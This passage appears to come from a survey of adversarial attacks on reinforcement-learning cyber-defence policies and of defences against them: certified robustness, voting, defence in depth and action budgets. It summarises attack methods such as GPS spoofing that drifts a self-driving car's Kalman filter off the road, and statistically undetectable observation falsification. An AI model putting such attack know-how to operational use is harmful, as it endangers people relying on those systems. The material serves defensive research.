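Once the defender's policy is fixed, finding the best attack is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's actions are the false reports, and its reward is the defender's loss. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations*, write the attacker's transition probabilities as

P̃(s′ | s, s̃) = Σₐ π(a | s̃) P(s′ | s, a)

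Here *s* is the true state, s̃ is the false report and *s*′ is the next true state. The first factor is the probability that the defender takes action *a* after seeing the report, and the second is the probability that this action leads to *s*′. Summing over all actions makes the defender part of the attacker's environment.

Suppose a defender isolates a machine with probability 0.9 if its alerts look high and 0.1 if they look low. The attacker spreads from a compromised machine with probability 0.05 if the defender isolates it and 0.6 otherwise. If the attacker lets the high alerts through, the chance of spreading is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.105. If the attacker reports low alerts instead, the chance is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.545. An attacker who doesn't know these numbers can learn which report works better by trying both.

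McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker can compute the best attack on a fixed policy efficiently, meaning the work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. This also holds for attackers who tamper with the defender's actions or with the system itself. The attacker in the proof sees the true state and everything the defender does, which few intruders could manage on a real network.

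The defender's problem is much harder. If the attacker can falsify observations, finding even a nearly optimal defence is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. A defender who knows exactly which attack is coming still has to act on incomplete observations, which is itself a hard problem. McMahan and colleagues show that an optimal defence can be found efficiently in many cases when the defender can see the whole state and nobody can falsify it.

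A simple example shows both the attack and the defence. An agent had to cross a ten-by-ten grid without stepping in lava, and the attacker could interfere only in two unmonitored areas. The agent's best ordinary route earned 3 points, but false observations in one of those areas led it into the lava and cut its score to −100. A route planned with the attacker in mind avoided both areas and still earned 3. A network defender may not be able to avoid its least trustworthy sensors, because they are often on the machines the intruder controls.

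### Training attacker and defender in turn

*Alternating* training uses a learned attacker to train the defender. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) is the main example. The designer trains a defender, holds it fixed, and trains an attacker to choose the false observations that most harm the defender's performance. The designer then holds the attacker fixed, retrains the defender against it, and repeats the cycle. Potteiger and colleagues used a similar cycle for network defence, but their attackers learned new sequences of actions and did not falsify observations.

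This cycle of retraining may not converge. Suppose a defender can check either alerts or login records, and an intruder can hide only one of them. If the defender checks alerts, the attacker learns to hide alerts. The retrained defender then checks logins, the next attacker hides logins, and the defender goes back to alerts. Each defender always catches the attacker it trained against but never catches the next one. A defender that picks which to check at random catches the intruder half the time, whichever one the intruder hides. Training against earlier attackers as well as the latest one should push the defender towards a compromise like this.

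Sun and Zheng consider alternating training potentially more robust than a penalty on changing actions, but too computationally demanding for large problems such as video games played from the screen image. It also gives no guarantee, since a defender that beats every attacker found in training may lose to one that the search missed. *Defensive distillation*, a method from the wider field, trains a second network to imitate the graded outputs of a first, which makes small input changes less likely to alter the decision. Schott, Delas and colleagues report in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) that models protected this way remain vulnerable to more effective attacks.

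### Preparing for every state that fits the observation

Sun and Zheng propose an agent that assumes its observation may be false. It considers every true state that the attacker could have disguised as that observation, and picks the action with the best worst case:

choose *a* to maximise the smallest Q(*s*, *a*) over all *s* in M

M is the set of possible true states, and Q(*s*, *a*) is the expected future reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. Suppose an agent can't tell whether a machine is clean or compromised, and the values are as follows:

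| Action | If the machine is clean | If it is compromised | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Investigate it | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| Isolate it | −5 | −1 | −5 |

The agent investigates, although this is not the best action in either state. An attacker can also waste the agent's time by using false readings to keep it unsure about every clean machine, because it will then investigate them all.

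The agent can shrink M by remembering its earlier observations. After each action, it works out which states the system could have moved to and keeps only those that fit the new observation. Suppose an intruder can take over at most one machine per step, no machine recovers, and the reported number of compromised machines can be wrong by up to two. A report of 3 means the true number is between 1 and 5, so one step later it must be between 1 and 6. If the next report is 7, the true number is also between 5 and 9, so it must be 5 or 6.

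If no number fits, either the attacker has exceeded the assumed limit or the agent's model of the network is wrong, and either case warrants an alarm. But an attacker who lies consistently can pass this check. Suppose the true number goes from 3 to 4 to 5 while the attacker always reports two fewer. The agent's range goes from 0–3 to 0–4 to 1–5. The true number is always at the top of the range, so some number always fits and the check raises no alarm.

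Sun and Zheng tested their agents on a simple navigation task, in which the agent had to find gold and avoid a bomb, and on two video games. They also tested the two parts of the method separately. In Pong, a model that removes noise from the image supplied the possible true states instead of memory. The scores are averages over ten episodes under one strong attack on each task:

| Method | Navigation task | Pong (from −21 to 21) |
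|---|---|---|
| Worst-case choice only | −71 | −21 |
| Estimate of the true state only | 46 | 18.8 |
| Both | 176 | 19.3 |

The navigation result is more relevant to security because most false positions in that task were valid positions, just as a faked alert count looks like any other alert count. The agent needed both parts of the method there. In Pong, the estimate accounted for nearly all of the benefit, because random specks on the screen don't look like a real game and a trained model can remove them.

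The method still requires a clean environment for training and, in the navigation version, an estimate of how far the attacker can move the observation. Sun and Zheng leave open whether an attacker could manipulate the agent's beliefs directly. They also proved a limit on how much the agent can lose by being pessimistic, but it grows with the number of possible states. A network of 100 machines, each either clean or compromised, has about 10³⁰ states, which makes the limit too loose to be useful.

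### False GPS positions for delivery drones

The clearest recent test of adversarial training against spoofing is *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026), which simulated delivery drones on two routes that cross and later merge. The drones broadcast their GPS positions, and a learned policy adjusts each drone's speed to keep it away from the others. Corrupted GPS therefore affects both a drone's estimate of its own position and the positions it receives from its neighbours.

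At each step there was a probability R, the corruption level, that a false observation replaced the true one. The false observation could be wrong by up to 60 metres in each direction, 2 metres per second in speed and 5 degrees in heading. Instead of searching for the worst one, the researchers calculated it with a formula:

false observation = true state − κ × sign(∇V)

V is the policy's estimate of future reward, its gradient ∇V is how that estimate changes with each reading, and κ is the most each reading can be moved. The formula moves every reading by its full limit in the direction that lowers the estimate. This takes a single calculation, so training needs much less computation. Training also rewarded the policy for acting similarly on true and false observations, and for staying close to a policy that had learned without any corruption. When the researchers removed the reward for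 staying close to that policy, the drones had many near-collisions even with accurate GPS.

With no corruption, the ordinary and robust policies were about equally safe. The ordinary policy kept near-collisions (two drones coming within 100 metres of each other) close to zero up to a corruption level of about 0.25, and the robust policy did so up to about 0.35. At 0.95, the ordinary policy had about 18 near-collisions per episode and the robust one about 5.

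The improvement has been shown only for this kind of corruption, in which each false observation was independent of the last. A skilled GPS spoofer first matches the true signal and then slowly drags the reported position away, so that the drone's apparent movement stays plausible. Zongo and colleagues did not cover such an attack and expect the advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent. They also compared their policy only with one that had no robust training, so the results don't show that it beats other robust methods.

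The formula picks the observation with the lowest estimated value, roughly the one in which the traffic looks most dangerous, but a spoofer who wants a collision would have more reason to make the traffic look safe. In security terms, the training seems to simulate provocation more than evasion, and a network agent would need practice against both.

### A proof from random selections of signals

A certificate covers every attack within a stated limit, so defenders don't have to guess which one comes next. For sparse attacks, the natural limit is the number of signals an attacker can fake, however large the changes are. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, obtain such a certificate by hiding most of the input. Unlike the random masking described earlier, their method comes with a proof. It draws many random selections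 of *k* signals out of *d*, classifies each selection separately and takes a majority vote.

If an attacker fakes ρ signals, the share of selections that contain at least one of them is

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Selections without a faked signal are exactly what they would have been without the attack, so their votes can't change. The attacker can change at most a share Δ of the votes. If the winning verdict has more than 0.5 + Δ of them, it keeps its majority.

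The table applies the formula to a policy with 100 signals, ignoring the small error from sampling the selections:

| Signals in each selection | Votes needed to withstand 3 fakes | Most fakes a unanimous vote can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.4% | 12 |
| 10 | 77.4% | 6 |
| 20 | 99.2% | 3 |

Smaller selections give stronger guarantees, but the classifier must then recognise an attack from only a few signals. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Using 45 pixels at a time, the system classified about 97% of the images correctly, and for more than half of them it certified that no change to 8 pixels would alter the verdict. With 5 pixels at a time, accuracy was about 32%.

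The system is harder to fool than the certificate guarantees, since the attacks tested had to change a median of 31 pixels. The certificate is also slow to compute, because a certified decision can take up to 100,000 classifications. In a later comparison, each decision took 0.3 to 5.4 seconds on a desktop computer, which may be too long for a policy that has to judge every file or connection.

### Voting by separate groups of signals

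Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the random selections with fixed groups. They divide the signals into groups that don't overlap, train one model on each group, and let the models vote. A faked signal belongs to one group, so it can change at most one vote. Changing one vote takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the other side, which narrows the gap by two. The number of faked signals that the verdict is certain to survive is therefore

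half the gap between the two sides, rounded down

Suppose nine groups vote on whether to isolate a machine, and the result is 7 to 2 in favour. The gap is 5, so the decision is guaranteed to withstand two faked signals. An attacker who fakes two signals in different groups can narrow the vote to 5 to 4 at most, and the policy still isolates the machine. Faking three could change the vote to 4 to 5, which would leave the machine connected.

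| Vote among nine groups | Faked signals it is certain to survive |
|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 4 |
| 8 to 1 | 3 |
| 7 to 2 | 2 |
| 6 to 3 | 1 |
| 5 to 4 | 0 |

The guarantee applies to groups of signals. An attacker who fakes every signal in one group still controls only one vote, so designers should put signals that one action can fake in the same group. If a designer spreads them across nine groups, that action could change all nine votes.

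This method needs only one classification per group, and in the researchers' tests it was hundreds to thousands of times faster than using random selections. Unlike with random selections, the guarantee also covers training, because each model learns only from its own signals. An attacker who has controlled a sensor since before the training data was collected still controls only one vote, provided the labels are correct.

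This approach lowers accuracy because each model uses only part of the evidence. When predicting temperatures to within 3 °C from 128 features, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 76.1% as the median guarantee rose from one feature to four. For house prices, it fell from 84.6% to 65.5% as the median guarantee rose from one feature to three. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test security data, where the loss could be larger. No model can detect a suspicious combination, such as the user's location and the login's origin, if the two signals are in different groups.

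### When half the sensors are false

If all sensors are equally informative, no voting rule can recover a system's true state once half or more of them report false values. This follows from a known limit in secure state estimation, the part of control engineering that deals with estimating a system's state despite false sensor readings.

The reason is the same for every method. Suppose a machine has ten sensors, and each correctly reports whether the machine is compromised unless an attacker has manipulated it. Five report that the machine is compromised and five that it is clean. The attacker could have manipulated either group. The readings are the same in both cases, so any rule must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one. Watching for longer doesn't help if the manipulated sensors keep giving plausible readings. If the attacker manipulates six sensors, a majority vote gives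 the wrong answer.

If only some sensors can detect a particular attack, the limit applies only to those sensors. When just two of the ten respond to a quiet intrusion, an attacker who fakes one of them leaves the defender with one reading for an intrusion and one against. But a defender who knows that a certain sensor can't be faked can use that sensor alone to decide whether there is an intrusion.

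### What lies outside a certificate

A certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If the only sign of a device's infection is the addresses it contacts, eight groups of signals may vote "harmless" and one "attack". The policy would then miss the infection, and the certificate would guarantee that faking any three signals won't change this decision.

New kinds of attack are the most important example. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained four intrusion detectors and set each to raise false alarms on about 1% of harmless connections. Zaro then manipulated known attacks by changing up to 42 features that an attacker could control, such as packet sizes and timing, within limits that let a typical feature roughly double. Separately, Zaro retrained the detectors with one family of attacks left out and tested them on that family:

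| Detector | Average share of unseen attack families caught |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 76.2% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 22.8% |

All four detectors caught at least 90.9% of the manipulated known attacks, and both tree-based models caught about 99.7%. An exact search for evasions within the limits confirmed the tree-based models' scores. Zaro had planned to use manipulated attacks as a stand-in for new ones, but dropped the plan when the results for the two differed so much. Although the manipulations changed rows of features and not real traffic, the results illustrate that a guarantee about small changes to known attacks provides little assurance about an attack that looks different from the start.

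The assumed limit on the attacker's changes can also be wrong. In Sun and Zheng's tests, an agent trained with the penalty that Zhang and colleagues proposed kept a perfect score in Pong when one standard attack changed each pixel by about 1% of its range. When the attack changed each pixel by about 6%, the agent lost almost every point. A proof that assumed a 1% limit would not have covered the larger attack.

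Certificates also apply to individual decisions. Suppose a defence agent can certify 95% of its decisions against two faked signals. If these decisions were independent, the chance that the next 20 were all certified would be only 36%. An agent that makes one decision every five seconds makes 20 in less than two minutes, and an attacker can wait for one without a certificate.

Finally, many certificates measure manipulation in a way that doesn't suit security data. Proofs developed for images often limit the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs. A small distance means a person would hardly notice the change to a picture, but it means very little for a program, because an attacker can add padding of any size without affecting how the program runs. The guarantee for monotonic classifiers avoids this problem.

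The robustness proof in *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) relies on a formula that does not fit its detector. The detector sorts a program's 2,381 features into groups of about 50. It then makes 50 copies of the features, deletes a random fifth of the groups in each copy, adds random noise to a tenth of the remaining features, and takes a majority vote across the copies. It uses a standard formula to convert the vote into a certified distance. That formula assumes noise on every feature, but in this detector most features receive none.

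Suppose, for example, that the verdict depends on one feature, with values below 0.5 meaning malware, and a malicious file has a value of 0.49. About 96% of the copies would vote "malware", and the formula would certify the file against any change smaller than about 0.2. But raising the feature by only 0.02, to 0.51, changes the vote of every copy in which the feature has no added noise. Those are 72% of the copies, so the verdict becomes "harmless".

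The detector may still be useful in practice, but the evidence is weak. It caught 99.86% of malware that an automatic tool had rewritten, but an ordinary classifier caught 99.80%, so the rewritten malware was hardly a test of either. The detector's catch rate stayed at the same level when Giri and colleagues also added random noise to the features, though random noise is much easier to resist than changes chosen by an attacker.

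Other researchers have tried to fit certificates to the ways malware authors change files. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) points out that attackers usually insert their changes at particular places in a file, so its method classifies separate chunks of the file instead of adding noise throughout. *RS-Del* (2023) gives certificates in terms of edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and replacements. Edit distance counts a byte inserted at the start of a file as one change, whereas a certificate that compares files position by position could count a million, because every later byte moves along by one.

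## Does defence in depth stop an attacker who fakes inputs?

Even a certified decision can be wrong, so organisations also use defence in depth, in which several safeguards are arranged so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. An extra safeguard helps against faked inputs if it uses evidence that the attacker has to fake separately. Safeguards that rely on the same faked signal tend to fail together, however many there are.

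### One decision, five layers

If an intruder controls the compromised machine from the earlier examples, where all four signals are 0.8, and fakes an alert count of 0, Policy A would leave the machine connected. Five layers of defence could prevent or limit such mistakes.

The first defence, authentication, uses signed reports to stop an outsider from reporting in the machine's name, but this intruder controls the machine and can make it sign a false report.

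Next, the system compares signals with each other and with the behaviour it expects. A network switch outside the machine also measures the outgoing traffic, and its reading is still 0.8. Heavy traffic from a machine that reports no alerts is a reason to look more closely, though it doesn't prove an intrusion.

A second model can then assess the machine using different evidence. The false alert count can't affect a model that uses only the switch's records.

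The fourth layer limits what the policy may do. For example, the policy may disconnect a machine for ten minutes but not erase its disk. These limits reduce the harm an attacker can cause by provoking the policy into acting, but they don't help in this case because the policy's mistake is to take no action.

Finally, the system can refer the case to a person when the other layers disagree. This adds protection only if the person looks at evidence that the intruder hasn't faked. An analyst who checks the same alert count will probably make the same mistake as policy A.

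### What independence is worth

Suppose three detection layers each miss one attack in ten, and the system responds if any of them flags an attack. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss an attack is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. But if all three read the same field and miss the same attacks, the system misses one in ten, and the second and third layers add nothing.

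Many systems probably fall somewhere between these extremes. The table assumes that some attacks fake a signal all three layers use, which defeats all of them, and that the layers otherwise fail independently. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall:

| Attacks that defeat all three layers through a shared signal | Attacks the system misses |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
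| 10% | 10% |

A shared weakness that affects only 1% of attacks makes the system miss about eleven times as many attacks as the simple multiplication predicts. A fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce the misses only from 1.07% to 1.01%. Testing each layer separately can't reveal the shared weakness, because every layer misses 10% of attacks in every row. Testers have to run the same attacks against all the layers and count how often they fail together.

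These figures are also averages over a fixed mix of attacks, but an adaptive attacker will choose the kind that works. Even if the layers are fully independent, an attacker with a fresh one-in-a-thousand chance on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The defender's best protection is then to detect failed attempts and respond to them.

The rule for combining the layers matters too. If each layer also raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless cases, and all errors are independent, the results are:

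| When the system acts | Attacks missed | False alarms | Layers to fool for evasion | Layers to fool for provocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any layer flags the case | 0.1% | 3.0% | 3 | 1 |
| At least two layers flag it | 2.8% | 0.03% | 2 | 2 |
| All three layers flag it | 27.1% | 0.0001% | 1 | 3 |

Making evasion harder makes provocation easier, and vice versa. A designer can partly avoid this trade-off by using different rules for different actions. For example, one flag might be enough to record a machine's activity in more detail, while isolating the machine could require two flags and erasing its disk could require all three.

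### How a cross-check can turn against honest sensors

Cross-checks often compare each new reading with the system's running estimate. An attacker who gradually shifts that estimate can make genuine readings look wrong. The clearest demonstration comes from self-driving cars, so it is an analogy for network defence rather than evidence about it.

Many self-driving cars combine GPS with motion sensors and a laser scanner, and match the scans to a detailed map. Civilian GPS signals are not authenticated, so an attacker can replace them with stronger fake ones, but engineers generally expected the other sensors to limit the damage. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested that expectation on the positioning system of Baidu Apollo, which robotaxis in China were already using.

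The system relies on a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements. It predicts the car's position from its motion, then corrects the prediction with each GPS or laser reading:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

For a single coordinate, K = P / (P + R), where P is the variance (squared standard error) of the prediction and R is the variance of the reading. The less certain the filter is of its own prediction, the more it follows the reading. To exclude wild readings, the filter treats a reading as an outlier if

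(reading − prediction)² / (P + R) > 3.841

The numbers below are illustrative. The true position is 0, GPS and the laser each have a standard error of 0.1 metres, and the attacker sends the largest false GPS position that the filter will accept:

| | Filter sure of its position | Filter unsure of its position |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the prediction | 0.1 m | 0.5 m |
| Largest false GPS position accepted | 0.28 m | 1.00 m |
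| Share of the false shift adopted | 50% | 96% |
| Error after the GPS reading | 0.14 m | 0.96 m |
| Next honest laser reading | Accepted, error falls to 0.09 m | Rejected as an outlier |

In the second case, the false reading leaves the filter with a wrong estimate and high confidence in it, so the filter rejects readings from the sensor that could correct the error. Shen and colleagues call this a take-over effect. In their tests, the errors grew exponentially over a series of readings until GPS dominated the estimate.

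Combining sensors helped most of the time. Even when the researchers calculated the strongest possible attack, the estimated position moved by less than 50 centimetres in 71% of the results, and it must move by more than 90 centimetres to drive the car off the road. The take-over appeared only when sensor noise and errors in the filter's algorithms made its estimate relatively uncertain.

The researchers therefore designed an attack that waits for such a period. It first sends small false shifts and measures how the car responds. When the car starts to drift, it increases the shifts exponentially. In tests on recorded sensor data from six drives, with the best settings and up to two minutes per attempt, the attack steered the car off the road at least 97% of the time and into the oncoming lane at least 91.3% of the time. With settings that an attacker could find through up to half a day of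 trials, the success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. The tests assumed that the attacker follows the car and tracks its position accurately.

A network defence that learns what is normal has a similar weakness if it judges new readings by an estimate that earlier false readings have shifted. Its estimate is probably least certain after a big change, such as a company-wide software update, and an intruder can wait for one. Comparing the GPS and laser readings directly would help. In the second column of the table, the same outlier test applied to those two readings gives 50, far above the limit, which would show that at least one sensor is wrong, though not which one.

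### When the observations contain no trace of the attack

Sometimes no check on the observations can reveal the manipulation. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, worked out when this happens. They compare how likely each possible record of observations and actions is with and without the attack. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities and is zero if they are identical. An attack is ε-illusory if

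KL(normal records ‖ attacked records) ≤ ε

If ε is zero, the attacked records have the same statistics as normal ones, and no test can do better than guessing. If ε is small but above zero, a defender can detect the attack in principle, though they may need a long record.

Their example has two possible states, which occur one-third and two-thirds of the time. In security terms, suppose a sensor should report "suspicious" in the first state and "quiet" in the second. An attacker who always reverses the report deceives the policy every time, but "suspicious" then appears in two-thirds of the reports instead of one-third. A more careful attacker can avoid that:

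| | No attack | Always reverse the report | Undetectable attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report when the state is suspicious | Suspicious | Quiet | Quiet |
| Report when the state is quiet | Quiet | Suspicious | Suspicious half the time |
| Share of reports that read "suspicious" | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Share of reports that are true | 100% | 0% | 33% |

An attacker does less damage when it has to stay hidden. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' version, the agent's average reward falls from 1 to 0 under the detectable attack, but only to 1/6 under the undetectable one.

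Similarly, the paired false reports in the 2018 experiment on a 32-machine network left the total number of machines reported as compromised unchanged, so a check on that total would not have detected them.

An undetectable attack is difficult because the attacker must know what normal records look like and control every observation the check uses. The system must also vary enough for false readings to pass as normal, as network traffic usually does. Franzmeyer and colleagues further assume that the agent can't observe its true reward while in use, so it doesn't learn that its decisions are turning out badly.

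A source outside the attacker's control can therefore expose the attack. Two-thirds of the reports in the example are false, so checking two randomly chosen reports against the true state would reveal at least one false report 89% of the time. An attacker who falsifies one report in a thousand would usually escape this check, but would also have far less influence over the policy. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that protection may have to come from hardware and the wider system as well as from better anomaly-detection software.

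### Several models against one attacker

In the 2018 presentation *Protecting the Protector*, Parikh, Stewart and Treit described a trained model that combines the scores of Microsoft's malware classifiers. The classifiers differed in their features, training methods, training data and settings. For example, some examined a file's structure, and others used its behaviour or its similarity to known files. The combining model accounted for 12% of the blocks made by the cloud service.

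With the false alarm rate set at 1%, the team judged the top model robust to the compromise of any one of the lower classifiers. When they added ten classifiers that gave random answers, the share of malware caught fell only from 96.18% to 95.85%, and the false alarm rate rose from 0.87% to 0.91%.

The test with one compromised classifier is more relevant to deliberate attacks, but several of Microsoft's models used related information. Three relied at least partly on fuzzy hashes, which measure a file's similarity to others, so one change to a file could affect all three.

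A real attack gives better evidence that diversity helped. Attackers generated fake traffic to quickly build a good reputation for a digital certificate. They had correctly guessed the main features Microsoft used, which were time, traffic and the certificate itself. Microsoft added models that used other features, and these filtered the fake traffic out of its training data. This worked against attackers who didn't know about the new features, but Parikh and colleagues do not report whether the attackers later adapted.

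A trained top model also creates a risk if it comes to rely on one lower model. In a small attack on Canadian businesses, three of the lower models scored a malicious PDF between 0.06 and 0.08, meaning it was probably clean, and a fourth scored it 0.99. One version of the top model scored it 0.91 and classed it as malware. A majority vote would have let the file through, so giving more weight to the fourth model helped in this case. But a system that relies on one model again depends on a single signal, and an attacker may need to fool only that model.

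The strongest evidence against combining weak defences comes from image recognition. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combinations, each against an attacker who knew the whole defence. One of them, feature squeezing, classifies the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a copy with smoothed pixels, and rejects the image as manipulated if the results differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy on a mix of normal and manipulated images, but they used attacks that took no account of the defence. The attacker who knew the defence succeeded on every image. On small colour photographs, beating the combination took less change to the image than beating the colour reduction alone.

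The researchers also combined three detectors that other teams had designed separately, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. An attacker only has to find an image that keeps the highest of the three suspicion scores below the threshold. The average change to the image needed, measured as straight-line distance, rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three, which was still too small for a person to notice.

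To find out why the combination added so little, He and colleagues built attacks against one detector at a time and tried them on the other two:

| Attack designed against | Fools the image detector | Fools the inner-layer detector | Fools the density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

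The first detector learns from the images, the second learns from signals inside the classifier, and the third measures how unusual the classifier's final internal signals are. An attack that evades either of the first two almost always evades the third, so the third adds little protection. Although the detectors were developed separately, they aren't independent, because they all depend on the same image.

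These results apply only partly to security. A 60% larger change to an image means little if a person still can't see it, but a larger change could matter if every change costs the attacker money or risks breaking the malware. Security systems can also give each model a different source of evidence, such as a file's contents, the network traffic or a login record, while three detectors examining one picture all share the same source.

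Another response is to use many more defences. *ATHENA* (2020) trains each classifier on inputs transformed in a different way and combines their outputs, for example by majority vote. It argues that two or three transformations are unlikely to work against every attack, whereas in a large and varied set, some can stop attacks that others miss. By the earlier calculation, adding defences helps only until shared weaknesses cause most of the remaining failures.

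The clearest favourable result for a reinforcement learning agent comes from a driving simulator. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, left a trained driving policy unchanged and filtered its observations in three ways. One filter added random noise, another rebuilt the observation with a network trained on normal driving, and the third kept only its main patterns of variation. The policy then acted on the average of the three results. The table shows collision rates over 100 episodes of each task:

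| | Highway driving | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Attack, one filter | 0.24 to 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Attack, all three filters | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The combination did far better than any single filter, but it was tested against a simple attack that shifts every reading in the direction that hurts the policy. The attacker calculated those shifts without accounting for the filters, as in the tests that first made feature squeezing look strong. Mohan and colleagues plan to try stronger attacks. They don't report how well the car drives with the filters on and no attack.

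All three filters receive the same observation, so they can't provide independent evidence about the road. They may remove small, unnatural disturbances, but a spoofed report of a car in the wrong lane could look like ordinary traffic. The network that rebuilds normal observations would then be unlikely to correct it.

### A second policy as a check

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) combines several layers of defence in one design, C-MADF. The system first uses past records to learn a causal model of which events tend to cause which others. With this model, it can question a report of heavy traffic from a machine with no matching program activity. The model also restricts the order of the system's actions, so that it must gather evidence after a first alert before moving to containment.

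Two policies then assess each permitted action. One is rewarded mainly for stopping threats, and the other for preventing disruptive actions that lack evidence. If they disagree too much, or if the explanation's quality score is too low, the system refers the case to a person.

The researchers tested C-MADF on CICIoT2023, a laboratory dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. They compared it with three existing detectors and with versions of itself that lacked one part:

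| System | Attacks caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Three existing detectors | 90.5% to 94.1% | 8.4% to 11.2% |
| C-MADF | 96.1% | 1.8% |
| Without the causal model | 95.9% | 59.4% |
| Without the cautious policy | 96.3% | 21.2% |
| Without the threat-seeking policy | 97.2% | 25.1% |

The fall in false positives is large, but the test data contained a far higher proportion of attacks than normal network traffic does. The published rates imply that about 85% of the examples were attacks. If only 1% were attacks, about two in three alarms would be false at the same rates.

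None of these results involves manipulated inputs. Zhang and colleagues define an attacker who distorts, delays or replays some signals and corrupts part of the training data, but they report no detection or false alarm rates under such an attack. They also assume that the attacker can't break the secure channels and that at least one trustworthy source of readings remains. Even under these assumptions, they expect the causal check to filter out only unsophisticated manipulation.

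Their main proof about false positives is simple. The system takes a disruptive action only if

the original policy would act, and the gate allows it

where the gate stands for all the extra checks. An added condition can remove disruptive actions but never create them, so it can't increase false positives. A gate that never opened would satisfy the proof too, since a system that never acts has no false positives. By the same logic, a gate can't reduce missed attacks, and an intruder who can keep it closed evades the defence. Zhang and colleagues state that the result is not a worst-case guarantee against arbitrary manipulation, corrupted training data or a wrongly learned causal model.

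A second result shows a limit on how much manipulation can raise the false positive rate. If the attacker can alter 5% of harmless readings, for example, the rate can rise by at most 5 percentage points. But all the extra false positives could fall on the one server the attacker wants to take offline.

The two policies are not fully independent, either. They have the same network design and differ only in their rewards. They also receive the same description of the situation, so a convincing false reading reaches both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the check may fail if the policies share a blind spot, and suggest using a different kind of model for each.

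### Limits on what the policy may do

Limits on an agent's actions apply whether or not it recognises a faked input. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, trained teams of agents for the fourth CAGE challenge under what the paper calls a safety contract. In each 500-step episode, the five agents together could make up to 50 machine restores, 20 firewall changes, and 10 restores without visible evidence of an attack.

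The best-behaved agents learned under a price for each kind of costly action, which training updated by the rule

new price = old price + 0.01 × (average use − budget)

with a minimum of zero. An average of 355 restores against a budget of 50 would therefore raise the price by about 3 at each update. There was also a hard stop, which blocked further actions of a given kind once its budget had run out. The table gives the results of the main test:

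| Defender | Episodes over the restore budget | Average restores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 0 | −6,792 |
| Fixed rules that restore after process alerts | 100% | 116 | −8,124 |
| Trained for reward alone | 100% | 355 | −3,979 |
| Trained with budgets | 0.3% | 15.5 | −6,992 |

On network layouts not used in training, the agents with budgets stayed within the restore limit in all 120 test episodes, while those trained for reward alone exceeded it every time. In separate, longer training runs, the agents with budgets exceeded the limit in 0.7% of episodes.

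So the limits reliably prevented excessive restores. But in the main test, the agents that obeyed them scored slightly worse than a defender that did nothing. Doing nothing also never exceeds a budget, so staying within the limits doesn't show that a policy protects the network. Silva reasonably argues, though, that a policy that breaks its operating limits can't be deployed, however well it scores.

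Following alerts directly can do more harm than good, even when nobody is faking them. In that situation, the fixed rules used more than twice the restore budget and did worse than doing nothing.

The limits also worked fairly well against an attacker that learned. Over 20 rounds of training against each fixed defender, the attacker lowered the score of agents trained for reward alone by up to 1,147 points, and that of agents with budgets by up to 476. Silva tested one trained team of each kind, and the attacker changed its own actions but did not falsify any observations.

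Falsified observations could undermine the contract. The system counts a restore as unjustified only if the agent sees no sign of malicious activity on any machine it monitors, so one fake alert anywhere in its view would make a restore of any machine count as justified. An intruder who suppresses the alerts would make necessary restores count as unjustified and use up the budget of 10.

An attacker could also try to exhaust the main budget. Each restore takes five steps, so five agents provoked into restoring constantly would use all 50 restores in the first tenth of an episode. The hard stop would then prevent them from restoring machines that the attacker really had taken over. The agents with budgets restored few machines in the tests and might resist such provocation, but the experiments did not include such an attack.

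### Safe defaults and how attackers can use them

A system also needs default rules for what to do when it is unsure. Each rule reduces one kind of harm but gives the attacker something new to exploit.

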